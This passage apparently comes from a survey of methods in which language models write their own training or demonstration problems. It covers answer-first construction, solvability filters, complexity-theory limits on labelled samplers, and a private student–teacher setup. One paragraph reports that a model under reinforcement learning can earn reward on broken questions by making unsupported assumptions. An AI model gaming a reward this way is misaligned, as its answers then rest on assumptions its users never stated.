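For comparison, Shao and colleagues also had the model write questions by plain imitation. They prompted it with only the seed questions, without a topic, target length or program, and kept the same vote and selection. In the table, "seeds alone" means the prompt contained the seed examples and nothing written by the model.

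| Task (accuracy, %) | Number of seeds | Seeds alone | Plain imitation | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 | 73.1 | 72.7 | 75.3 |
| GSM-Hard | 4 | 62.9 | 59.3 | 64.7 |
| SVAMP | 4 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 80.5 |
| ASDiv | 4 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 80.6 |
| SingleOp | 4 | 92.5 | 91.5 | 93.4 |
| Colored Objects | 2 | 82.7 | 92.7 | 93.8 |
| Colored Objects | 4 | 94.4 | 93.1 | 97.3 |
| Repeat Copy | 2 | 71.9 | 53.1 | 87.5 |
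| Repeat Copy | 4 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 |

OpenAI has since retired text-davinci-003, and current models solve almost every GSM8K problem, so the scores are out of date. The differences between the columns are still informative. On GSM8K, the full method gained 2.2 points over the seeds, or about 29 of the 1,319 test problems, while plain imitation gained nothing. Having eight demonstrations instead of four does not by itself explain the gain, because eight simple examples written by people scored only 71.8%.

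On GSM-Hard, which contains the GSM8K problems with larger numbers, plain imitation did worse than the seeds alone. On SVAMP and ASDiv, two other collections of word problems, it did about as well as the full method. Writing a program first seems to help mainly on problems that need several steps.

Repeat Copy shows the largest differences but provides the weakest evidence, because the test has only 32 items. The model has to follow instructions such as repeating a phrase three times and inserting another word at intervals. The scores with two seeds (71.9%, 53.1% and 87.5%) represent 23, 17 and 28 correct answers, and with four seeds the full method was ahead by a single item. Still, a plausible reason for the drop to 53.1% is that two of the eight demonstrations in that prompt were badly formed. One asked for "The sun is bright" five times, with the emphasis on a different word each time,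 but the sentence has only four words.

Shao and colleagues also compared the model's demonstrations with good real ones. They chose eight problems from GSM8K's training set by solution length and wrote the programs for them by hand. These demonstrations scored 77.0%, so the model's own examples had closed a little over half of the gap between the four random seeds and the best demonstrations the researchers could pick from thousands of real problems. The real problems were logically more complex than the model's, and their reasoning was less straightforward.

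### Questions without answers

Shao and colleagues tested what each part of the backward process contributed by removing the parts one at a time and examining the eight demonstrations that resulted on GSM8K with four seeds. When the model wrote a question for a given topic and number of steps without first writing a program, only three of the eight demonstrations were correct. Four of the five flawed ones posed questions that had no answer. One asked for the average of the whole numbers in a 4 × 4 grid, each between 0 and 255, without giving the numbers. When the model wrote the program first, all eight demonstrations were correct.

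Eight demonstrations are a small sample, but a separate check found a difference in the same direction. Shao and colleagues inspected 25 random examples from each method and found errors in two from the full method (8%) and six from plain imitation (24%). A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in four. The full method made fewer errors even though its questions were more complicated, averaging 8.3 steps against 5.4.

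Writing something that looks like a problem is much easier than solving one, and the question about the grid has the wording and format of a real exercise. Making a question answerable takes some of the work of solving it, because the writer has to decide which quantities the solution needs and how they fit together. It need not take all of that work, since the writer of the office problem could choose any calculation involving an office. The experiment therefore supports a weaker version of the claim that writing is easier than solving, namely that a sound problem with many steps is easier to write only to the extent that the writer can choose the steps.

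The model's record at plain imitation fits this reading. Of 25 examples it wrote, 19 (76%) were acceptable, close to its success rate of about 73% at solving GSM8K problems. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because an acceptable example needed a correct solution as well as a sound question, and the vote had already removed some of the failures. But they don't suggest that the model is much better at writing examples than at solving problems.

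The flawed demonstrations had all passed the vote. One of them, from plain imitation, described 80 students whose average quiz score was 75% and asked how many scored 95% or higher, which an average isn't enough to determine. At least two of the three programs must still have produced the same number. Agreement between a model's attempts is evidence that the model is consistent, but a model can also make the same guess repeatedly when a question is unanswerable.

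Flawed demonstrations lowered accuracy surprisingly little. Without the programs, five of the eight demonstrations were wrong, but the model still scored 73.8% on GSM8K, slightly above its score with the seeds alone. Removing the target number of steps lowered the score more, to 72.0%, even though seven of the eight demonstrations were then correct. Long demonstrations apparently mattered more than correct ones for text-davinci-003 on this test, which agrees with the finding in *Social Learning* that wrong solutions barely affected GSM8K scores. On Colored Objects, where the model answers questions about the colors and positions of things in a row, leaving out the reasoning chain had a larger effect, lowering the score from 97.3% to 92.2%.

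With the topic word removed, all eight demonstrations on GSM8K were correct, but five were about discounts or tax. The score fell by about two points on GSM8K, and from 93.8% to 80.2% on Colored Objects with two seeds.

### How later methods keep problems answerable

A broken question does more harm in training than in a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts questions and receives a reward when its answer matches the stored one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes finding many broken questions in its training material, and explains that a model can sometimes earn the reward on such a question by assuming something the question doesn't state. The model then learns to make unsupported assumptions. The team also removed questions on which a strong model did worse than a weak one, because the stored answers to those questions were more likely to be wrong.

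*MathDebugger* (2025) provides a test set of faulty model-written questions, based on GSM8K and a harder collection called MATH. It sorts the faults into four types: poor or ambiguous wording, missing conditions, contradictory conditions and unrealistic results. Writing the solution first mainly prevents missing conditions. It is less useful against unrealistic results, such as Olivia's purchase of $420 worth of dogs with $222, because a program that subtracts 420 from 222 runs without error.

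Several newer methods also use provisional solutions. For *SAND-Math* (2025), a model wrote 23,437 questions, each with a solution meant only to keep the question solvable. As in Synthetic Prompting, other solutions later replaced these in the training data.

*CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) measures the effect of this kind of planning. A model studies some seed questions and reasons step by step (the "chain of thought", or CoT, in the title) about what a good new question would need, then writes the question and an answer. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote the data, and a related model, Qwen3-4B-Base, then trained on it with reinforcement learning. The figures are the trained model's average scores on four reasoning tests.

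| How the questions were written and filtered | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, no filter | 49.5 |
| Self-Instruct, repeated attempts must agree | 53.6 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, no filter | 53.0 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, repeated attempts must agree | 55.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, attempts must match the writer's answer | 57.2 |
| The same, with 10,000 questions instead of 2,926 | 58.7 |

Reasoning before writing improved the score by 3.5 points, nearly as much as filtering the ordinary Self-Instruct questions afterwards. The best filter compared the writer's intended answer with the answer the model reaches from the question alone, a check that Synthetic Prompting had left out. If the two differ, either the question does not express what the writer intended or one of the answers is wrong, so it makes sense to drop the question. The filter removes wrong labels as well as bad questions,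 so the gain from filtering does not show how many more of the questions were valid.

*ReverseMath* applies a stricter version of this test. Its hidden number comes from an existing problem, so the intended answer is known before the new question is written. A second model then tries to solve the question. It either returns an answer or reports that several answers are possible or that the text reveals the number. The question is kept only if the model returns an answer equal to the hidden number. Under this rule, the solver would have to reach 916 on the office problem, and an answer of 1,000 would expose the ambiguity in the wording.

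Other methods have a model judge the question directly. The verifier in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives separate verdicts on the problem and its solution. It is also instructed to reject problems whose intended answer is "no solution", since otherwise a writer could present a contradiction as a trick question. *Code2Math* (2026) uses a separate agent, which is prompted to look only for broken mathematics and to ignore whether the problem is interesting or hard. *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (2025) provides 2,147 problems from synthetic sources for testing such judges, with labels for each kind of mistake in the wording or the mathematics.

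A judge may share the writer's blind spots, especially if both are the same model. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) reduces this risk by using different models. Llama-3.3-70B wrote problems in areas where language models tend to fail, which made its drafts prone to errors. After removing invalid, incomplete and ambiguous problems, the researchers obtained answers from DeepSeek-R1, o3 and GPT-5, checked whether the three agreed, and validated the results by hand. Three separately trained models are less likely to fill a gap in a problem with the same guess than three attempts by one model, but the manual check suggests the researchers did not want to rely on agreement alone.

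*FLAMES* measured how many sound problems a solvability filter can discard by running a published filter on MATH500, a set of 500 human-written problems with known answers. The filter accepted only 349. It rejected harder problems more often, discarding 14% at the easiest of five difficulty levels and 49% at the hardest. Student models trained on synthetic problems that had passed the filter did no better than those trained on problems chosen by simpler quality checks.

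## Starting from the answer: integrals, extracted facts and the limits of the trick

Multiplying 83 by 97 on paper takes a few seconds and gives 8,051. Finding the two factors of 8,051 requires a search. The simplest way is to try each prime number in turn until one divides it exactly, which happens at 83, the 23rd prime. The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the numbers. In September 2026, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) published the two 135-digit factors of a 270-digit number, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The search took ten days and used the equivalent of about 30 years of computing time on a single graphics processor, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). A laptop can multiply the two factors in far less than a second.

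This means that people can set factoring problems that they could never solve. They choose the primes first and publish only the product. This is answer-first construction, which Shao and colleagues used when they had a model write the program before the question. In symbols, with g as an easy procedure for turning an answer y into an input x:

y ~ P(answers), x = g(y)

The pair (x, y) can go straight into a dataset, because nobody has to solve x.

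The writer chooses how often each answer appears, but the procedure determines what the problems look like and can leave clues in them. For example, 8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7², so it factors as (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. This shortcut takes one step because the two primes are close together. If the writer always chose primes this close together, a solver could learn the shortcut, answer every question correctly and still be bad at factoring.

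### Integrals from derivatives

Calculus has a similar pair of operations. Differentiation finds how fast a function changes, and integration reverses it. You can differentiate any formula made from the usual functions by applying a few fixed rules, but integration is much less predictable. Some simple formulas, such as exp(x²), have no integral that you can write using the usual functions.

Lample and Charton (2019) used this difference in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* to make training data for a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. The network read a function as a string of symbols and wrote out its integral. A random generator produced the problems, so the experiment tests the method of starting from the answer rather than a language model's ability to write problems.

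Their backward method draws a random function F, differentiates it to get f, and stores f as the problem and F as the answer. Suppose that F is

F(x) = arcsin(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)

The derivative of arcsin(u) is u′/√(1 − u²), so the problem is to integrate

f(x) = (16x³ − 42x² + 2x) / √(1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)²)

In this form the answer is fairly easy to spot, because u is still visible in the brackets. Multiplying out the square hides it, and the expression under the root becomes −16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1. Mathematica, a leading commercial algebra program, could integrate the first version but not the expanded one, which Lample and Charton's network solved.

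They also used a forward method, which draws a random function, uses SymPy, a free algebra program, to integrate it, and discards the function if SymPy fails. This method is slow and can only produce problems that existing software can solve. SymPy solved only 30% of the problems built by the backward method, so the forward method could not have produced the rest.

The table shows how well networks trained on one kind of problem solved the other kind. Each network had 50 attempts at each problem, and the problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. A program can check an attempt by differentiating it.

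| Training problems | Accuracy on forward problems (%) | Accuracy on backward problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 |

Both methods begin with a random formula of up to 15 operations. The forward method uses the formula as the problem. These problems averaged 19 symbols and their solutions 50. The backward method uses the formula as the answer and differentiates it to get the problem. These answers averaged 21 symbols and the problems 70. A network trained on backward problems therefore learns that integrals are shorter than the functions being integrated, which is usually false for forward problems.

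The backward method almost never generates some short, ordinary problems, such as integrating x³ sin(x). The integral is −x³ cos(x) + 3x² sin(x) + 6x cos(x) − 6 sin(x), and a random generator is very unlikely to produce those four terms with exactly those coefficients. The network trained on backward data failed on simple functions of this type.

Lample and Charton's remedy was a third method, based on integration by parts. It draws two random functions F and G, with derivatives f and g, and uses the rule

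∫Fg = FG − ∫fG

If the dataset already contains the integral of fG, integration by parts gives the integral of Fg, where f and g are the derivatives of F and G. For example, the integral of sin(x) is −cos(x), so the integral of x cos(x) is x sin(x) + cos(x). This method produces short problems with longer solutions and needs no solver. Adding these problems to the backward-trained network's training data raised its accuracy on forward problems from 27.5% to 56.1%, but accuracy rose above 90% only when the training data included forward problems too.

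The choice of test also affects the comparison with commercial software. On 500 problems built backward, the network scored 98.4% with a single attempt, while Mathematica scored 84.0% with a 30-second limit. But the network had trained on 40 million problems from the same generator, and Mathematica's designers built it for integrals in general.

Even the scores on backward problems may be too high. Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026), in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, cite an analysis in which up to 74% of the test expressions differed from training ones only in a constant or a sign. *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* (2024) identifies another clue in the backward data. If a problem contains a fraction, the denominator almost always includes x² or a higher power, since differentiating a fraction normally squares its denominator.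 That paper and *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) propose generators based on classical integration algorithms, which produce more varied expressions.

Shafiq and colleagues also describe an answer-first method for Gröbner bases, which are simplified versions of systems of polynomial equations and can take a very long time to compute. Kera and colleagues drew a random basis and scrambled it into a messier system with the same solutions. The lengths of the problems were skewed here too. A proposed basis is hard to check, unlike a proposed integral. It is easy to test whether a set of equations is a Gröbner basis, but not whether it is the basis of the original system. Making problems with known answers can therefore be easy even when checking someone else's answer is hard.

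### Sentences from facts

Differentiation and multiplication are exact, so the stored answers are certain to be right. Many language tasks have no exact procedure for getting from an answer to an input. A language model can do that step instead, though it will make some mistakes.

*Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation* (Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues, 2023) tried this with closed information extraction, the task of listing every fact in a text as a subject, a relation and an object, using only the names in a fixed catalogue. The catalogue came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had 2.7 million entities and 888 relations. The GPT-3.5 models used in the paper could not do the task directly because they had no information about which names the catalogue contained.

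A model can write a text for a given list of facts without knowing which names the catalogue uses, since they are already in the prompt. Suppose the list contains (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw) and (Marie Curie, spouse, Pierre Curie). A model can easily write "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, married Pierre Curie." To recover the list from that sentence, it would have to know that the catalogue has a relation called "place of birth" and not, say, "born in". Extracting the facts is hard mostly because the model lacks this information, whereas factoring is hard because of the search.

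A handful of facts picked at random rarely makes a plausible text, so Josifoski and colleagues moved through Wikidata from one entity to its neighbors, favoring entities they had already selected. They also repeatedly raised the probability of choosing relations that had seldom come up. Two GPT-3.5 models then wrote the texts: code-davinci-002 wrote about 1.8 million for training, and text-davinci-003 wrote a separate test set of 50,000.

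To check the quality, they took 50 lists of facts from REBEL, the largest earlier dataset, which was built by automatically matching facts to existing text. Each model wrote a new text for each list, and human annotators recorded which facts each text expressed.

| Source of the text | Facts in the text that were on the list (%) | Facts on the list that were in the text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL | 29.4 | 56.1 |
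| code-davinci-002 | 57.4 | 70.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 84.8 | 78.5 |

Both models beat REBEL, but the one that wrote better produced only test data. Code-davinci-002 wrote the training texts, leaving out about 30% of the facts it was supposed to include and adding many others. Writing texts was easier for these models than extracting facts, but their texts were far from perfect.

Josifoski and colleagues then trained two copies of a small model with 220 million parameters, one on REBEL and one on the model-written texts. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses facts or adds wrong ones. On the test set from text-davinci-003, the model trained on REBEL scored 34.6 and the one trained on model-written texts scored 91.4. When every relation counted equally, the scores were 13.9 and 93.1.

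Some of this gain comes from choosing the answers first, which made the data less skewed, as it had in Self-Instruct. In REBEL, 46% of the relations appear fewer than 32 times, and the model trained on it almost never found them. The rarest relation in the training set written by the language model appears 65 times.

The gain disappeared on real text. Josifoski and colleagues labelled 360 REBEL passages by hand, and the model trained on written texts scored 48.1 on them, while the model trained on REBEL scored 62.2. When every relation counted equally, both scored about 33. The REBEL-trained model has an advantage on these passages because a few common relations dominate them. The passages also contain statements that the catalogue cannot express, such as "He plays the guitar". The model trained on written texts had rarely seen a sentence whose main point it should leave out, because every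 training text was written to fit a list of facts. As with the integrals, a model did much better on problems made in the same way as its training data. A larger model, with 770 million parameters, scored 61.3 on the real passages.

The method can also work backwards from documents. *S³-R1* (2026), which trains models to look up information and answer questions, gives a model several documents and has it write a new question that can only be answered by combining them. A second prompt checks that the documents contain the answer. *Backprompting* (2025), which makes data for filters that detect health advice, has a model suggest what question a text might be answering and then write a new answer to that question. The original text is only a starting point, because the aim is to produce text that resembles a chatbot's writing.

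### One-way functions

In all these examples, solving was hard for a particular program or model. Complexity theorists, who study how much work problems require, ask whether anyone can make problems with known answers that no efficient method can solve. A method is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.

Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, illustrates the question with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. As a schoolboy, Gauss is said to have embarrassed a teacher by adding the numbers from 1 to 100 almost at once. Impagliazzo imagines that the teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge and looks for a problem Gauss cannot solve. Grouse must be able to show the class the answer afterwards, much as the puzzle setters in *The Token Games* had to supply their own solutions.

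Grouse can do this if one-way functions exist. A function f is one-way if f(x) is easy to compute from x, but no efficient method can usually recover x, or any other input with the same output, from f(x). Multiplying two large random primes is a leading candidate. Grouse picks a random x, computes y = f(x), and asks Gauss for an input that f maps to y.

Without one-way functions, Grouse cannot succeed. Any method of making problems with answers starts from random choices r, such as a series of coin flips, which determine both the problem and its answer. Computing the problem from r is easy. If there are no one-way functions, reversing that step is also easy, so Gauss can find choices that lead to the same problem, repeat Grouse's method with them and get the answer.

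Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for one possible world without one-way functions. Hard problems are easy to write there, but nobody can write them together with their answers. Grouse can still give Gauss problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. Pessiland is therefore an extreme case of writing problems being easier than solving them.

Nobody has proved which kind of world we live in. Impagliazzo pointed out that people believe factoring is hard only because they have failed to find a fast method. This was still true in late November 2026, when America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) reported rumors of an AI breakthrough but found that no laboratory had published a factoring algorithm.

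P ≠ NP is roughly the claim that checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. P contains the problems that efficient methods can solve, and NP contains those whose solutions they can check. According to the survey *Average-Case Complexity*, whether P ≠ NP would guarantee one-way functions is a long-standing open question. So even a proof of P ≠ NP might not show that anyone can write hard problems with known answers. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In* (2022) describes a partial advance by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass, who found a natural problem about describing data with short programs that is hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist.

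To be useful, training data only has to contain problems that are hard for the model being trained. They don't have to be hard for every efficient method, as inverting a one-way function would be. The problems in the two earlier cases weren't that hard, since a trained network could solve nearly all the backward-built integrals and a fairly small model learned to extract facts from written texts. In both cases, training on answer-first data removed much of the difficulty that had made the data useful.

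### What a generator of labelled problems must leave out

*It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proved a limit on what such generators can cover when the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. A standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of true-or-false statements can be made true by some assignment of truth values to those statements.

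A formula with the answer "yes" is easy to make. We pick the truth values first and write only clauses that they satisfy, and any satisfiable formula can be made this way. For the answer "no", there is no single assignment to start from, because every assignment has to fail. We could plant a contradiction, such as "A is true and A is false", but the contradiction is a short proof that the answer is "no". Most researchers believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof that they are unsatisfiable.

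Yehuda and colleagues assume a general version of this belief, NP ≠ coNP. For yes-or-no questions, NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are easy to check, and coNP contains those whose "no" answers do. Their result is about a sampler, an efficient program that makes random choices and outputs a problem with its correct label. The argument is short:

1. Run the sampler and write down the random choices behind the problem it produces.
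2. Anyone can rerun the sampler with those choices and see the same problem come out with the same label, so the list of choices is a short proof that the label is right.
3. Every problem that the sampler can produce therefore has a short proof of its answer, including when the answer is "no".
4. If the sampler could produce every possible problem, every "no" would have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP.

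If NP ≠ coNP, an efficient sampler for an NP-hard problem must miss some cases, and telling "yes" from "no" among the cases it does produce is not NP-hard, though it may still be hard. One example is the question "Does 8,051 have a prime factor smaller than 80?" The factors 83 and 97 are a short proof that the answer is "no", and a similar list of factors would prove a "yes". The theorem doesn't rule out an efficient sampler for questions like this, but nobody knows how to answer them efficiently for large numbers. The theorem is therefore compatible with Grouse writing questions that Gauss can't answer.

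Yehuda and colleagues call efficient samplers for NP-hard problems "hopelessly biased", but the theorem shows only that these samplers miss some cases, not how many or whether those cases matter in practice. They did construct an artificial NP-hard problem in which the first bit gives the label for almost everything an efficient sampler produces. They suspect that milder versions of this are common.

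Yehuda and colleagues trained networks to judge whether the results of one database query will always be among the results of another. A slow but exact program labelled a small set of query pairs, and the researchers then made 99 variants of each pair using changes that keep the label the same. Networks trained on 15 million pairs made this way averaged 94.2% on new pairs from the same procedure. The networks did worse on a complete list of 537 million small pairs, even though answering "no" every time would have scored over 90%. They did worse still on large pairs that the exact program had labelled directly.

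This is good evidence that a test built like the training data can overstate a model's ability, but little evidence for the theorem. The theorem describes what happens as problems grow without limit, so it doesn't apply to a complete list of small queries. The large pairs were also at the top of the size range used in training, which may explain part of the drop.

The theorem does not limit language models that write inputs without labels. Yehuda and colleagues state that it covers only generators that supply labels, and they note that anyone can write a random formula without knowing whether it is satisfiable. A model that is very bad at judging satisfiability could in principle write every formula. In practice it might not, because models often repeat themselves.

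The limit applies again once something labels the inputs. A model that writes formulas and an efficient model that labels them together form a sampler, if the labels are always right. So if the writer can produce every formula, the labeller must get some wrong or decline to answer. An exact solver avoids these failures, but it can take so long on hard cases that labelling millions of them is impractical. School arithmetic and translation are not NP-hard problems of this kind, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt that a strong model could label every example correctly.

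## A small model writes the problems and a large model labels them

Hartmann and colleagues used four tasks, including school arithmetic and translation, to test the idea that a model can write problems it cannot solve. They were motivated by a practical problem with small models on phones, which can read a user's messages and notes but are often too weak to answer questions about them. A large model in a data center would do better, but the user may not want to send it anything private. In their system, the small model (the student) writes similar problems that contain nothing private, and the large model (the teacher) labels them.

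### One exchange with the teacher

In what engineers call a cascade, a small model answers the questions it can and passes the rest to a larger one. Companies use cascades to save money, and an ordinary cascade forwards a hard question as the user wrote it. Here, the small model, called the student, must treat its data as private, so it can't forward the question as written. Neither it nor the large model, called the teacher, starts with any labelled examples, and they communicate only once. The student sends a query, the teacher sends back labelled examples, and the student uses these as demonstrations to solve the original problem.

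Hartmann and colleagues simplified the setting in two ways. The student always queries the teacher, whereas a real cascade would first check whether the student needs help. Both models also have the template for each task, so the student can't improve just by learning the answer format, as it could on GSM8K in *Social Learning*.

The student can ask for help in three ways:

1. **Description.** The student describes the type of problem it faces, and the teacher writes and solves examples of that type. For the problem about Jana's puppies, the student's description was "Division and ratios problem involving percentages."
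2. **New problems.** The student writes new problems of the same kind, such as the one about the bag of marbles, and the teacher solves them.
3. **Replacement.** The student keeps its own problem but changes the names, numbers, places and other details. The teacher solves the altered version.

If x is the private problem, S the student and T the teacher, the second and third methods work like this:

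x′₁, …, x′ₖ ~ S(x)

y′ᵢ = T(x′ᵢ)

ŷ = S((x′₁, y′₁), …, (x′ₖ, y′ₖ), x)

The teacher sees only the altered problems x′, and the student gives the final answer ŷ.

In one problem, the Smith family wants to fill a swimming pool that is 14 feet wide, 25 feet long and 4 feet deep. The pool company tells them to multiply the volume by 5.9 to get gallons, and it charges $0.10 per gallon. The student changed this to the Johnson family and a hot tub of 8 by 12 by 3 feet, with a factor of 6.4 and a price of $0.15. The Smiths would pay $826 and the Johnsons $276.48, so the student can't use the teacher's answer directly, but it can follow the worked solution, which finds the volume, converts it to gallons and multiplies by the price.

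Hartmann and colleagues also tested a shortcut, telling the student to replace details without changing the answer and then copy the teacher's most common answer. On GSM8K, Nano-2, the smaller of their two students, reached 9.4% of the teacher's score by copying, compared with 55.9% when it learned from the solutions. Even Pro, a much stronger student, reached only 18.3% by copying, because it had trouble rewriting a problem without changing its answer. Copying worked much better for classification, where the altered text usually belongs to the same class as the original. They did not try it on translation, where the teacher would need most of the private sentence to produce a correct translation for the student to copy.

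### How much the help was worth

All the models came from Google's Gemini 1.0 family. The main student was Nano-2, which has about 3.5 billion parameters and can run on a phone. The teacher was Ultra, the largest of them. Besides GSM8K, the tasks were intent recognition (deciding which of seven things a user wants from an assistant, such as a restaurant booking), Subj (deciding whether a statement is subjective or objective) and translation from English.

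The table gives the student's score as a percentage of the teacher's score on the same task. In every column except the first, the student had eight labelled examples in its prompt. The real examples were arbitrary ones from the dataset, with correct labels. The translation scores use BLEURT, an automatic measure of how close a translation is to a reference translation.

| Task and student | No examples | Description | New problems | Replacement | Real examples |
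|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Nano-2 | 11.3 | 36.7 | 45.6 | 55.9 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K, Pro | 85.4 | 78.6 | 91.6 | 98.3 | 91.1 |
| Intent recognition, Nano-2 | 70.9 | 82.7 | 92.3 | 94.6 | 92.4 |
| Subj, Nano-2 | 55.6 | 74.2 | 71.0 | 79.7 | 74.2 |
| English to Basque, Nano-2 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 74.8 | 91.0 | 72.9 |

Ultra solved 87.8% of the GSM8K problems, so multiplying the first row by 0.878 converts it to ordinary accuracy. Nano-2 solved 9.9% of the problems with no examples and 30.6% with real ones. It solved 32.2% with help based on descriptions, 40.0% with new problems and 49.1% with replacement, so even the best method left it wrong about half the time. Pro reached 86.3% with replacement, close to the 87.8% of its teacher, Ultra.

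Replacement came first in every row, but it involves the least writing, because the student starts with a sound problem and only changes the details. New problems are the better test of whether a weak model can write useful examples, and the results were mixed. For Nano-2 on GSM8K, new problems beat real examples by 9.4 points of ordinary accuracy, too large a gap to attribute to chance on a few hundred problems. For Pro on GSM8K and Nano-2 on intent recognition, they were about as good as real examples.

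On Subj, new problems did worse than real examples, scoring 71.0 against 74.2. The difference in ordinary accuracy, 65.5% against 68.5%, is small enough that it could be chance. Still, Nano-2 scored only 51.3% on Subj with no examples, barely better than guessing, so good examples had a lot of room to help. New problems may do worse because the student's examples resemble the statement it has to classify and often belong to the same class, while a random set of real examples usually shows both classes. Replacement has this problem too, but the altered statement is so close to the original that the two usually share a label. When the student copied the teacher's label after replacing the details, it scored 74.3, about the same as with eight real examples.

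Descriptions were the least reliable. They lowered the GSM8K score of Pro, the stronger student, from 85.4 without help to 78.6. The query sometimes revealed private details while omitting information needed to solve the problem. For a long word problem about a florist's incomplete order, the student wrote that the problem was to determine how many red roses Fred must deliver to appease Sandra. This query includes both names but none of the quantities needed for the calculation.

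### What a curious teacher could learn

Differential privacy, the standard mathematical approach to protecting personal data, adds enough random noise to hide any one person's contribution. It works well for statistics about many people, but the student may have only one private problem, and noise that hides the problem would also hide what the student needs help with. Hartmann and colleagues instead followed contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information goes only where it is appropriate. For a medical question, it may be appropriate to share a user's symptoms but not their name.

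Deciding what is appropriate is hard to automate, so the researchers instead measured the entity leak, which is the share of names, places, numbers and similar details in the original problem that also appear in the query. Ultra identified these details, and the researchers checked some of its results by hand.

The other measure, the mapping leak, assumes that the teacher's operator already has the user's original problem x and wants to know which of 100 queries came from it. The operator uses the student's model to calculate how probable each query is as a continuation of x, and picks the most probable one:

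guess(x) = the query qⱼ with the highest P(qⱼ | x), for j = 1, …, 100

The mapping leak is the share of correct guesses. Random guessing would give 1%. The next table shows both leaks for Nano-2 on GSM8K, along with its ordinary accuracy.

| Query | Accuracy (%) | Entity leak (%) | Mapping leak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 32.2 | 2.7 | 16.4 |
| New problems | 40.0 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| New problems, two private problems grouped | 40.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
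| New problems, four private problems grouped | 35.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Replacement | 49.1 | 1.2 | 53.8 |

Replacement hides the details well but leaves the story intact. For example, Raul's trip to the bookshop with $87 became Emily's trip to the ice cream shop with $92, and anyone who has Raul's problem can see where Emily's came from. The operator matched 53.8% of these queries to their originals, compared with 5.4% of the newly written problems. On Subj, the figures were 43.3% and 6.2%. On intent recognition and translation, all the figures were below 6%, probably because short commands and sentences have less structure to recognize.

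This test is deliberately pessimistic, since few operators would have the complete original. An operator who did have it would learn that this user had this problem, which could matter if the text were a known document or a message that someone else had leaked. Replacement is the better choice for a user who worries only about names and numbers. New problems are safer if the operator might have other information about the user, but they lower accuracy on GSM8K by about nine points.

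Grouping makes new problems safer still. The student puts several private problems in its prompt and writes one set of new problems for all of them, which mixes their features and reduces the number of calls to the teacher. The labelling budget is the number of teacher labels per private problem:

labelling budget = number of written problems / number of private problems in the group

If two private problems share eight written ones, the budget is 4. On GSM8K, this halved both leaks without lowering accuracy. On the other tasks, grouping two problems lowered the student's score. For Basque, it fell from 74.8 to 68.2, below the 70.8 that the student got with no help. Grouping is most attractive when labels are scarce. In one comparison, accuracy was higher with one label for every eight private problems (32.5%) than with one label for each (29.0%), because problems in a large group can share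 several demonstrations.

### Do the scores show that writing is easier?

Hartmann and colleagues did not count the valid problems, so we can't tell from their scores whether Nano-2 writes valid problems more often than it solves them. Their GSM8K scores are good support for a different version of the claim, that the inputs a model writes can be useful even when that model would label them badly. Nano-2 solves about one GSM8K problem in ten without examples, so most of its own labels would probably be wrong. But after Ultra labelled the problems Nano-2 wrote, they helped Nano-2 more than real examples did.

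The written problems had two advantages over the real ones, though. They imitated the problem the student was trying to solve, while the real examples were arbitrary. Ultra also wrote their solutions, which may be easier to learn from than the ones people wrote for GSM8K. Ultra wrote the solutions in the method with descriptions too, and that method scored only 1.6 points more than real examples, so Ultra's solutions alone probably explain little of the gain. The other 7.8 points more likely came from how closely the student's problems resembled the original.

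A fairer comparison would use real problems chosen for their similarity to the private one, with solutions by Ultra. It would also help to know how the student does when it labels its own problems, but the experiment includes neither condition.

The gain is also a poor measure of how many problems were sound, because *Social Learning* and Synthetic Prompting both found that GSM8K demonstrations can help even when they are wrong. Ultra classified Nano-2's answers to 500 problems and found calculation errors in 42.8% of them when Nano-2 was given real examples, but in only 32.2% when it was given new problems. This suggests that Nano-2 learned from the solutions how to set out its arithmetic, which it could do even if a problem was slightly broken. In one private problem, James's insurance cost 60% more than normal after an accident. The student's version mistakenly applies the increase to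 the accident itself, saying that John "had an accident that was 75% more expensive than usual," but the intended calculation for the year's insurance is still clear: $150 × 1.75 × 12 = $3,150.

In translation from English, the student can write valid inputs far more often than it can translate them, because nearly any English sentence is a valid input. Even when Nano-2 had eight real examples, Ultra judged only 38.4% of its Basque translations correct. The advantage depends on the direction of translation, since a student translating from Basque would have to write Basque sentences.

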